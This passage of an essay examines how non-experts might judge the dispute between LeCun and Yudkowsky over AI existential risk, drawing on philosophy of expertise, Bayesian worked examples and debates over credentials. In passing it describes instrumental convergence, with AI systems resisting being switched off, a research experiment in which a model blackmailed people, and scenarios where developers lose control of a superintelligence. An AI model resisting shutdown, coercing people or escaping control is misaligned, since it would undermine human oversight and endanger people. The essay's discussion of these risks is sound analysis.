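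*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested what 111 AI specialists, mostly academics, knew about the arguments for existential risk. Nearly all knew logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Much of the case for existential risk depends on this idea, which is that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to do certain things, such as protecting themselves from being switched off. Safety researchers knew ideas like this better but knew slightly less about machine learning.

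Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried may read more about the risks. An astronomer can also reject astrology without learning its vocabulary. The sample was small too. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Still, the gap between knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of the arguments about superintelligence was large, so a machine learning credential is good evidence of the first but poor evidence of the second.

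In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky recalls people telling him to come back when he had a PhD, which he considers a bad reason to get one. A PhD would have given laypeople little evidence of how well he understood the arguments about AI risk.

### Interests and past predictions

People's interests can distort what they say even when they aren't lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has an interest like this, a layperson who knows nothing else should trust the other.

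LeCun and Yudkowsky both have a personal stake in the dispute. LeCun worked for Meta when they argued, and according to LeCun and Manyika he is now executive chairman of another AI company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Strict limits on AI development could cost him a great deal. Yudkowsky works for an institute that depends on donations from people who fear AI, and his reputation has depended on the danger being real for more than twenty years. One of Mowshowitz's readers supposed that LeCun wrote his tweets partly for Meta's personnel department. Another replied that LeCun could have kept quiet, since Meta wasn't telling him how much time to spend arguing about AI safety on Twitter.

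Asking more people doesn't always help, because a whole field can share a bias. Most machine learning researchers would lose something if governments restricted their work, and AI safety researchers would find it harder to raise money if everyone stopped worrying. Hinton's warning is more persuasive in this respect because he gave up a job at Google to make it freely.

Goldman thinks past predictions may be the best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether a solar eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

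Nobody can check predictions about superintelligence that way yet, so a layperson has to go by what LeCun and Yudkowsky said about earlier AI. LeCun, for example, spent years advocating self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. He was right that it would work, but he told Manyika he had not expected its main success to be with text. A fair comparison would require many cases like this from both men.

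### Whether laypeople can use these tests

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman has picked the right signs of expertise but argues that it takes an expert to read them. A well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who isn't good at debating. Scientists have to rely on one another constantly, so only someone who knows the field can tell whether they do so too much. To use other experts' ratings, a layperson has to know which of those experts to trust, which was the original problem. In long-running disputes, each side has people with excellent credentials and accuses the other of groupthink and self-interest, and the two sides disagree even about whose predictions came true.

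Levy compares the layperson who tries to settle such questions to an epistemic trespasser, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for an expert who passes judgement on a field outside their competence. If a physicist is unreliable about epidemiology, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better. Levy argues that people instead extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts universities will trust the professors they employ, and a reader who trusts Yudkowsky will trust the researchers he praises. Both rely on credentials or endorsements, and neither can independently show that their initial trust was well placed.

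There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman assumes his laypeople are competent and unbiased. Drawing on work by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they report that people pay attention to a speaker's past performance, what the majority thinks and whether the speaker has a reason to be careful. But people also prefer messages that fit what they already believe, and whole groups can go wrong in the same direction. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes people who defend false beliefs about Covid-19 vaccines by citing Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on the technology behind the vaccines. These people considered credentials but picked the wrong expert from among those who had them.

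Levy's argument is strong against using these tests to decide whether LeCun or Yudkowsky is right, but weaker against using them to adjust one's confidence, since he accepts that they filter out some unreliable speakers. A layperson also doesn't have to choose a side. If people as well qualified as Hinton and LeCun disagree, and no one outside the field can tell which of them is mistaken, a layperson has reason to doubt both that the danger is ridiculous and that disaster is almost certain.

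### When an endorsement can replace a degree

In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree, sent some of his theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan often couldn't prove his results, but Grundmann counts him as an expert because he was so often right. Hardy could see how good the work was, and once he said so, others had little reason to care about the missing degree.

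Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people with credentials and 1,000 without them speak publicly about a technical subject, and that 60 of the credentialed speakers and 50 of the others are reliable. A listener who knows nothing else should think a credentialed speaker 60% likely to be reliable and an uncredentialed one 5% likely, so it makes sense to pay attention to the credential.

Now suppose that an independent specialist examines each speaker's work, and that such specialists endorse half of the reliable speakers and 2% of the unreliable ones. Among the people without credentials, they endorse 25 of the 50 who are reliable and 19 of the 950 who are not. An endorsed speaker from this group is reliable in 25 cases out of 44, or about 57% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures:

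| Chance that the speaker is reliable | Nothing else known | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a credential | 60% | 97% | 43% |
| Without a credential | 5% | 57% | 3% |

An uncredentialed speaker with an endorsement is almost as likely to be reliable as a credentialed speaker about whom the listener knows nothing else. In this example, the credential multiplies the odds that someone is reliable by 28.5, and the endorsement multiplies them by 25. The credential is still useful when there is an endorsement, because a speaker with both is more likely to be reliable than a speaker with only one. A listener who could check the speaker's argument completely would need neither, because the argument would then "screen off" facts about the speaker, meaning that those facts would add no further evidence.

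The result depends heavily on how rarely specialists endorse unreliable people. If they endorsed 10% of unreliable people instead of 2%, an endorsed speaker without credentials would have only about a 21% chance of being reliable. The result also depends on who picks the specialist. An unreliable speaker who asked 100 specialists, each with an independent 2% chance of saying yes, would have an 87% chance of getting at least one endorsement. A single admiring quotation on a book cover is therefore much weaker evidence than the opinion of a specialist the listener chose in advance.

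It is also unclear who the specialists in AI risk are. One participant in the online discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus on the existential risks...?* observed that the subject isn't an established field like climate science. The participant thought that technical AI researchers may be the best available judges, but that their job is to make progress on particular problems and they don't usually forecast where AI as a whole is heading.

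Russell and Norvig's textbook discusses Yudkowsky's proposals, which is a kind of endorsement and more than most writers without a degree can claim. But a specialist's endorsement supports only the claims it covers, and Russell and Norvig did not endorse his near-certainty of disaster.

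## The reply that arguments stand apart from whoever makes them

Defenders of people like Yudkowsky often say that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, so critics should answer the argument rather than bring up the speaker's schooling. Yudkowsky worked out a careful version of this reply in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), sixteen years before his article in *Time*. He accepts that a speaker's authority is evidence, but argues that it stops being useful once the listener fully understands the speaker's reasons.

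### The geologist and the delinquent

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur who hears two surprising statements about rocks. Arthur thinks the one from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, is 10% likely. Neither speaker gives reasons, so Arthur can judge the statements only by who made them.

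Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references. Ernie's explanation relies on several leaps of faith, though he insists it is the best he could give anyone. Arthur again assigns a probability of 90% to the first statement and 10% to the second.

Someone who has fully understood an argument has little to learn from the speaker's credentials, but knowing the credentials still leaves a lot to learn from the argument. Suppose Barry and Charles now produce equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and finds them accurate. Barry's fame then gives him a small advantage at most. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David stays far ahead, whether they are both physicists or both clowns.

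### Why the expert's opinion drops out

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It is on for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the sidewalk 9% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate. The sprinkler screens off the night because, in this example, night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler.

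He thinks that truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain:

$$\text{truth} \rightarrow \text{argument} \rightarrow \text{expert belief}$$

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments tend to accept the claim. A layperson who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and so that it is probably true. Someone who has already examined the argument doesn't need to infer its existence from the expert's belief.

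The result follows from the chain in one step. Let $T$ be whether the claim is true, $A$ how good the argument is and $E$ what the expert believes. In the chain, $E$ depends on $T$ only through $A$, so the probability of all three together is $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)\,P(E\mid A)$. Therefore

$$P(T\mid A,E)=\frac{P(T)\,P(A\mid T)\,P(E\mid A)}{\sum_{t}P(t)\,P(A\mid t)\,P(E\mid A)}=\frac{P(T)\,P(A\mid T)}{\sum_{t}P(t)\,P(A\mid t)}=P(T\mid A)$$

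where the sum covers the two cases in which the claim is true and false. The factor $P(E\mid A)$ is the same in both cases, so it cancels and the expert disappears. In Yudkowsky's notation, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

One reader complained that this assumes what Yudkowsky wanted to prove, because a medieval scholar might have held that authority decides what counts as evidence, and so have drawn the chain in a different order. Another reader answered that evidence often changes experts' minds, but their opinions never change the evidence. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer when someone questioned the chain in the comments on a later essay, *Hug the Query*. He said that giving a physical theory's supporters more authority would not make the theory true. He called the chain a first approximation and acknowledged that bias and chance also affect what experts believe.

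The result fails if the truth can affect the expert's opinion other than through the argument, and Yudkowsky admits that it can. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't discover what a speaker has omitted just by studying the argument presented. Bias and chance don't undermine the result, since they only make the expert a worse guide to the argument.

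He also says that the listener must know enough to follow the technical steps, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". Even a listener who follows every step may be unable to judge some of them, because few arguments reduce to pure mathematics and some steps call for intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. He adds that he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". But the main steps in the case for AI catastrophe aren't algebra, and experience of training systems ought to count for something in judging, for example, whether training tends to give a system goals that its makers didn't intend.

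### How good a judge the listener has to be

Most people who hear an argument about AI understand some of it. The better they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, the less they need an expert. This is easiest to see with invented numbers.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 surprising claims, 1,000 are true, and someone has put forward an argument for each of the 10,000. A "sound" argument here is one that makes no mistakes and rests on good evidence, though good evidence can still point the wrong way. Logicians use the word more strictly, so that a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. If the argument is sound for 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, then 800 true claims and 900 false ones have sound arguments.

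If a perfect judge of arguments finds the argument for a claim sound, the claim is among these 1,700, and the chance that it is true is 800 out of 1,700, or 47%. An expert who says the argument is sound tells the judge nothing new, so the figure stays at 47%, which is Yudkowsky's result. A perfect judge can therefore find an argument sound and still think its conclusion slightly more likely to be false than true, because the claim was so improbable to begin with.

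Suppose an ordinary listener finds 90% of the sound arguments convincing, but also 50% of the unsound ones. An expert judging the same arguments accepts 90% of the sound ones and only 10% of the unsound ones. The table shows the results of both judgements for each group of claims, and its last two columns count only claims whose arguments the listener found convincing.

| | All claims | Looks good to the listener | Expert agrees | Expert disagrees |
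|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, sound argument | 800 | 720 | 648 | 72 |
| True, unsound argument | 200 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| False, sound argument | 900 | 810 | 729 | 81 |
| False, unsound argument | 8,100 | 4,050 | 405 | 3,645 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,680 | 1,792 | 3,888 |
| Share that are true | 10% | 14% | 37% | 4% |

The listener finds the arguments convincing for 5,680 claims, of which 820 are true, so finding an argument convincing should raise the listener's estimate that the claim is true only from 10% to 14%. If the expert agrees, the chance rises to 658 out of 1,792, or 37%. If the expert disagrees, it falls to 162 out of 3,888, or 4%, which is lower than before the listener heard the argument.

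A listener who asked the expert without reading the argument would reach 31% if the expert said yes. Reading the argument as well adds only six points. For this listener, the expert's opinion counts for far more than their own, although both have read the same argument.

These figures assume that the listener and the expert make their mistakes independently. If we already knew whether an argument was sound, learning that the listener liked it wouldn't help us predict whether the expert would. But some flaws are hard for anyone to see. If every unsound argument that fooled the expert also fooled the listener, the expert's agreement would bring the listener to 30% instead of 37%.

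The figures also hold only if the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the argument. Suppose the expert tells the perfect judge, "This is sound as far as it goes, but other evidence persuades me that the claim is false." If experts say this three times as often about false claims as about true ones, the odds that the claim is true fall from 8:9 to 8:27, and the perfect judge's confidence in it should fall from 47% to 23%. Even someone who could judge the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* perfectly would therefore have reason to ask specialists what the book omits.

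### Evidence closer to the question

In *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky turned the idea into advice to look for the evidence that bears most directly on the question. Lord Kelvin had far more authority in physics than the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics. Someone who knew only this should have bet on Kelvin and against their aeroplane. Someone who could follow the brothers' calculations, and found that Kelvin had none, should have cared much less about his reputation. Once the plane had flown, neither his reputation nor the calculations mattered much.

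The same advice applies to accusations of bias. As Yudkowsky says, a person may have biased reasons for saying that the sun is shining, but that doesn't make it dark. When supporters of AI safety attribute LeCun's opinions to his salary, they don't address whether those opinions are right, just as critics who bring up Yudkowsky's schooling don't address his arguments.

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky is right, by the time anyone can, it will be too late. The nearest substitute is experiments on today's AI systems, which bear more directly on the question than anyone's CV, though these systems are weaker than the ones he fears. Direct observation can also depend on trust. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky would have believed his eyes if the Wright brothers had been professional magicians. Weiss-Blatt made a similar point about the blackmail experiment when she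 complained that the audience should know how many prompts the researchers had gone through to get the result.

Yudkowsky accepts that people often lack the background, information or time to check the calculations. They then have to judge the speaker, and he thinks they should do so with a sense that something is missing.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, replied in the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority* that its conditions hardly ever hold. He said that only a few technical fields have both full technical arguments and a substantial audience able to understand them, and that people in those fields rarely bother to present such arguments. Even when they seem to, he said, they often present only a small fraction of what convinced them.

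Hanson's last point is the strongest objection to this reply. If the published argument isn't the speaker's real reason, a listener who has judged the argument could still learn something from the fact that the speaker believes the conclusion. A specialist may have better reasons than the ones she published but never have written them down. An amateur may have been convinced for poor reasons and found better-sounding ones later.

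Yudkowsky answered that this was "surely true", and that it is a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible words over mathematics one can't understand. But he thought people usually trust authority too much when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. He said that experts also conform to each other's views, and that errors in mathematics go unnoticed.

In 2024 another reader wrote that the opposite was now true of a large part of the public. This reader said that popular cranks debate and explain better than most experts, and that their audiences wrongly believe they understand enough to judge. A single flaw can make an argument fail, and a partial check may miss it. A third reader suspected that people appeal to authority when it agrees with them and to argument when it doesn't. None of them offered data, but the audiences the 2024 reader described closely resemble the listener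 in the table, who feels competent and misjudges about half of the unsound arguments.

Another commenter described a high-school student who goes through a mathematical proof line by line and finds nothing wrong with it. A mathematician glances at the same proof and says it is invalid. Although the student has seen the whole argument, it is still sensible to believe the mathematician. Screening off requires the listener to know how good the argument is, and reading every word of it isn't enough to know that.

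Yudkowsky himself named global warming as a subject on which people shouldn't follow his advice. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that someone who tried to check them all would do even worse than someone who tried to choose an authority. AI risk is an awkward case by this standard because it involves fewer observations and more reasoning about systems that don't exist, which makes the argument easier to read but not necessarily easier to judge.

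### Epistemic learned helplessness

If listeners like the one in the table know how easily they can be fooled, they might do better to ignore persuasive arguments altogether. Scott Alexander (2013), a psychiatrist and blogger popular among LessWrong readers, defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees who would accept a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander at first agreed, but then decided that accepting conclusions this way would be a terrible habit for most people.

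As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes caused by the planets, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who each had seemingly overwhelming evidence for a different explanation of Noah's flood. Since the explanations couldn't all be true, he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should simply believe the professors. If someone now gives him a brilliant argument for a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

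This follows from Bayes' theorem, though it sounds closed-minded. If 90% of unsound arguments had looked good to the listener in the table, the same rate as for sound ones, 900 true claims and 8,100 false ones would have passed. True claims would have made up 10% of those that passed, the same share as at the start. An argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if sound arguments persuade the listener more often than unsound ones.

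Gwern Branwen, another writer, pointed out in the comments that whether the policy works also depends on which arguments a person tends to hear. If half of someone's beliefs are false but 90% of the arguments they hear are true, their beliefs would become more accurate if they accepted every argument. Another commenter doubted that someone who heard mostly true arguments would end up with so many false beliefs. Few people think that 90% of the arguments they hear for the end of the world are correct, so Branwen's exception rarely applies here.

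For readers who know little about machine learning, Alexander's policy is at most a reason not to let a single book move them very far. It seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they make a clever argument for a strange conclusion and most of their readers know little about the field. But Alexander limits the policy to carefully constructed arguments in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. His policy also depends on an expert consensus. Archaeologists are nearly unanimous about Velikovsky, but AI researchers aren't unanimous about existential risk, so deferring to them doesn't settle what to believe.

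One commenter, celandine13, respected the essay but thought Alexander had given up too soon. When she was confused about claims that machines would reach human-level intelligence, she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers until she was confident enough of her own view. When an interesting claim sounds strange but isn't obviously false, she looks it up and reads one scholarly paper. If she is still unsure and interested, she reads several more and asks experts she knows. Another commenter replied that he knew scientists with doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax.

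Her method is better than either trusting or ignoring a persuasive book, but it doesn't replace authority with argument, because she relied on a good education in mathematics and had AI researchers to ask. People without those advantages depend on someone else to publish the objections. Alexander noticed that creationism was easier to deal with than fringe history because biologists had answered the creationists point by point, while historians rarely did the same for fringe history. Experts who dismiss Yudkowsky only for lacking a degree leave the public in the same position as Velikovsky's readers, with one side's arguments and no reply to them.

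Alexander didn't want everyone to adopt his policy. He wrote that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A society therefore needs some people to examine such arguments properly, and a larger number to wait for their findings.

### "Hero licensing"

Ten years after *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky went further and questioned why critics ask for credentials at all. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he had begun the Harry Potter story that Weiss-Blatt later mocked. A masked stranger, plainly Yudkowsky from 2014, tells his younger self that the story will become the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on a popular website. The younger Yudkowsky says he would have given that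 level of success about a 10% chance.

A fan-fiction enthusiast called Pat Modesto is appalled, and asks what Yudkowsky has written that could justify 10%. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that he has announced a plan too ambitious for his social standing and Pat wants proof that he already has the standing to attempt it. Pat later makes his own estimate. He discards 90% of the 500,000 stories as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky can get into the top tenth of those, Pat gives him a 1 in 500 chance of being the best, then lowers this to 1 in 1,000 to allow for better stories on other sites.

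Pat is taking what forecasters call the outside view. In *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Kling quotes Alexander's explanation that people who take the inside view weigh the evidence and go with whichever side seems stronger, while those who take the outside view notice that they feel sure they are right, but that most people in their situation have been wrong. Yudkowsky objects that a critic can nearly always find some group of failures to put a person in, and so can predict failure for anyone who tries something new.

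The story's success supports him less than it seems to. If he had written down 10% in 2010 and Pat had written down 0.1%, the success would have been a hundred times as likely on his estimate as on Pat's. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, after he knew the outcome, and the stranger admits that Pat's questions had never occurred to him in 2010. A successful author can always look back and find a doubter to refute, and the many authors who had similar hopes and failed don't write dialogues about it.

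When the conversation turns to AI, a bystander, Maude Stevens, says that if controlling smarter-than-human AI were such an important problem, Yudkowsky wouldn't be one of the few people working on it. She first says that researchers on related topics already have it covered. When that fails, she says that research funders must have looked into it and found it unimportant, and then that they must have decided to wait. Yudkowsky asks where the papers with these conclusions are. He suspects that Maude keeps inventing explanations because she can't accept that someone of low standing has noticed something important that the experts missed.

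He had the stronger argument here. The leading AI companies now employ people to work on the problem, so the lack of interest in 2010 didn't reflect a considered judgment that it was unimportant. Their interest supports his view that the problem deserved attention, but not his view of how it will end.

His explanation of Pat's and Maude's motives is harder to defend. When he tells Pat that the question is really about status, Pat replies, "Ad hominem; you haven't answered my question." One of the essay's readers agreed with Pat, who was only predicting future performance from past performance. By the standard of *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky should have discussed whether the prediction was good before discussing why Pat made it. He also tells Pat that his 10% comes from an intuition he can't put into words. That may be true, but it gives Pat no argument to examine, so Pat can judge the 10% only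 by what is known about the speaker.

Other readers explained why they would ask to see a licence. One said that helping someone takes resources, so he wants a hard-to-fake sign that the person has thought the plan through. Another said that anyone may use their own resources on something harmless, but those who ask others for resources, or who might harm others, should have to show they know what they are doing. He asked whether Yudkowsky would also abolish medical licensing.

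This is a good answer to *Hero Licensing* where governments are concerned. A bad Harry Potter story only wastes its readers' time, and nobody needs permission to write one or to think about AI. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would affect everyone, so governments are entitled to ask for evidence of competence before they adopt it, though a degree would be weak evidence. The principle also applies to the companies trying to build superintelligence, because they could harm others and have not shown that they know how to prevent it.

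Another reader worried about what the public would learn from Yudkowsky. He remembered a meetup where an academic, in front of a newcomer who seemed to believe in psychic energy, described how badly science often works. He thought most people either trust science or don't, and he would rather they trusted it. Someone persuaded that credentials don't matter in the dispute over AI may draw the same conclusion about vaccines.

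Pat's surname refers to "epistemic modesty", the view that people should usually defer to experts over their own judgement. Lewis (2017) defended a strong version of this view in the same week that *Hero Licensing* appeared. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he argued that in most cases people should pay hardly any attention to the view they find most persuasive, and should follow an idealised consensus of experts. This is nearly right for the listener in the table, since the expert's opinion is worth much more than their own. But a perfect judge would gain nothing from an expert who had seen only the same argument. Some people also have to work through the arguments themselves, or the experts would have no informed consensus for anyone else to follow.

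### Who can set the speaker aside

Yudkowsky's reply works best against critics who could check his argument themselves. A machine learning researcher or philosopher who has time to read it has no good reason to judge it by his lack of a degree. Field's survey suggests that many AI specialists have not yet examined the argument.

General readers can use part of this reply, because they are usually better placed to find a gap in an argument than to be sure there isn't one. In the example above, an argument that looks good to the listener raises the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 14%, but one that looks bad lowers it to 4%, because this listener seldom rejects a sound argument. Without knowing anything about Yudkowsky and Soares, a reader of The Argument's review can see that their case needs two further assumptions and can ask whether the book supports those assumptions. A reader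 who finds no gap has reason to take the book seriously and see what specialists think of it, but not to become nearly certain of disaster.

Legislators are in a better position than most readers because they can pay people to check the argument. A Senate committee could give it to several specialists who disagree about AI risk and ask each to write down which step fails and what has been left out. The committee would then have much less need to know about Yudkowsky's education. Television viewers can't do this. Someone who hears him for thirty seconds gets a conclusion with almost none of the reasons for it, as Arthur did with the geologist and the delinquent, and can sensibly ask who he is.

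## Whether machine learning or philosophy is the relevant training

The claim that AI could cause human extinction involves several questions, and researchers who train neural networks are the best people to ask about only some of them. Critics who say that people like Bostrom trained in the wrong discipline usually think the right one is machine learning. Anyone who wanted specialists to check Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would first have to choose which specialists to ask.

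### Five questions in one claim

Machine learning researchers can help predict how fast AI will improve because they know which methods work and where those methods run into limits. The prediction also requires judging how much money companies can raise for chips and power, which economists are better placed to do, and how far past trends will continue, which calls for statistics and some history.

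Experience with machine learning matters most for finding out what goals training produces. Researchers can reward a model for one kind of behaviour and then test it in a situation that was not in its training. Philosophers can help explain what it means for a program to have a goal, and what would follow if it had one. People didn't need to train a network to come up with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, but they need experiments to find out whether real networks behave that way.

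The question of whether humans could keep control of a system smarter than they are resembles a computer security problem. Security specialists assume that an intelligent opponent will look for any weakness they missed, whereas someone who has spent a career making models more accurate may never have had to plan for an opponent.

How governments and companies would respond is a matter for political scientists, lawyers, economists and historians. LeCun's argument that corporate law already restrains powerful entities and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for a treaty backed by force both fall within these fields, in which none of the three is a specialist.

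When people reason about something that has never happened, probability theory and philosophy can stop them from contradicting themselves but don't supply the right probabilities. Forecasters get good at predicting elections partly because they soon find out whether they were right. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis as saying that predictions about the arrival of human-level AI are very far from meeting the conditions under which researchers have found combined forecasts useful.

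The first four questions form a chain. Let $S$ be the event that someone builds a superintelligence, $G$ that its goals conflict with human survival, $L$ that its developers lose control of it, and $F$ that everyone else fails to stop it. The probability of extinction by this route is

$$P(S)\times P(G\mid S)\times P(L\mid S,G)\times P(F\mid S,G,L)$$

If each of the four steps has a probability of 50%, the product is about 6%. If each is 90%, it is 66%. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction has to be nearly 99% sure of each step on average, including those outside their own discipline. A specialist in one subject could show that the danger is small, but could not establish alone that it is large. For example, if machine learning researchers established that $G$ was only 2% likely, the product could not exceed 2%, however badly governments behaved.

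Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected to doomsday scenarios because they need a long series of steps, each of which could fail. But there may be more than one such series. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that someone could build a malicious AI on purpose. Its dangerous goals would then not have to arise by accident, though the other steps would still have to happen.

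### A subject without a field

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considered the narrower question of when "transformative AI" might arrive. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and its staff had spent several years writing reports on the subject.

Answering even this question took many kinds of knowledge. Comparing AI models with brains requires neuroscience as well as AI. Estimating what a much larger model would cost to train means fitting curves to past costs. Economists and economic historians can say whether explosive growth is plausible, and philosophers of probability can say what to infer from decades of unsuccessful attempts to build such AI. Karnofsky concluded that no job or credential made anyone an expert on the whole question,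 and that no established field studied it.

He objected in particular to relying only on AI researchers, as surveys of their forecasts do. He compared this to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from predicting its effects. He also doubted that this forecasting belonged in a university department, since most political scientists don't work on predicting election winners.

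The comparison with oil companies is useful, but it also applies to Open Philanthropy, which had already decided to spend money on AI risk. Karnofsky responded by having outsiders check the reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed the report on training costs, and economists the one on growth. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. This is better than no checking, but an economist who approves the report on growth hasn't approved the conclusion Karnofsky drew from all the reports together.

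Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the people discussing these questions were few, similar to one another and insular. He disagreed that everyone should wait for a mature field with hundreds or thousands of experts, because that might take decades and the technology might arrive first. He also thought that critics were more likely to find the flaw in his argument if more people took it seriously, and that anyone who ignored every idea that lacked a consensus could never act early on a new danger. These are good reasons to investigate and prepare for AI risk, but they don't justify confidence about how it will turn out.

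If no academic field studies the future of humanity, Yudkowsky can't be said to lack a degree in it, but a broadcaster also can't cite one when introducing him or LeCun as an expert on the subject.

### Doing the work and talking about it

When no credential fits, it helps to ask what a person can do. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to have an interesting conversation about the work with those who do it, but not enough to do it themselves. Collins and Evans were describing their own position as sociologists who study scientists. According to a review of a later book of theirs (American Scientist, 2008), contributory expertise includes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use without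 being able to put it fully into words.

Neither kind of expertise requires a formal credential. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and Collins and Evans argue that in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. AIDS activists in San Francisco had more success with medical researchers, but only after learning the language of the science.

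Leahy has contributory expertise in building language models. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have at most interactional expertise in it. They can describe how training works and discuss it with researchers, but they rely on researchers to know what usually happens when somebody tries something new. They do have contributory expertise in other parts of the problem. Soares, for example, has it in how an idealised agent should make decisions.

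The distinction also limits what machine learning researchers can claim. Collins and Evans say that scientists speaking outside their own specialism should count as ordinary citizens, because experience, not degrees, distinguishes those at the centre of a controversy from other scientists. LeCun is at the centre of debates about how neural networks learn, but he is a well-informed citizen on the question of whether governments could restrain a superintelligence. Brooks complains that people who fear AI "don't work in AI themselves", which is a good reason to prefer his opinion about robots but a poor reason to prefer his opinion about politics.

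Comparing Yudkowsky to the sheep farmers, as his admirers may like to do, is too generous to him. The farmers had watched sheep graze on mildly radioactive grass for years, because a nuclear plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. Yudkowsky can't have gained that sort of experience from two decades of thinking about superintelligence.

Collins and Evans also give little help with the question that most divides the two sides, which is whether a field counts at all, before anyone asks who is an expert in it. Astrologers have long experience and a skill that outsiders can't imitate, but nobody thinks they should advise on technical decisions. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields count. They suggest only that a group's knowledge should be continuous with the relevant science. Much AI safety research now passes that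 test, because it consists of experiments on the same models that other researchers study. The older arguments about superintelligence are harder to classify.

### Trespassing in both directions

Levy took the idea of experts trespassing on fields outside their competence from Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Its main example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, and Pauling's background in chemistry gave him neither for clinical medicine.

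Ballantyne calls questions that belong to several fields "hybridized" and gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, on which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have evidence. The question of whether AI will kill humans spans an even wider mix of fields. A philosopher who says confidently what goals neural networks will have is trespassing on machine learning, as a machine learning researcher who says confidently that society will cope is trespassing on political science and history. Yudkowsky fits Ballantyne's definition of a trespasser less neatly, since it concerns people with established expertise in another field.

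Ballantyne has no objection to investigating another field's questions. He objects to holding confident opinions about them. On this view Bostrom did nothing wrong by writing a book about AI, but both LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need a defence. Ballantyne considers three:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
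- The trespasser's own evidence settles the matter.
- The trespasser's skills transfer to the new field.

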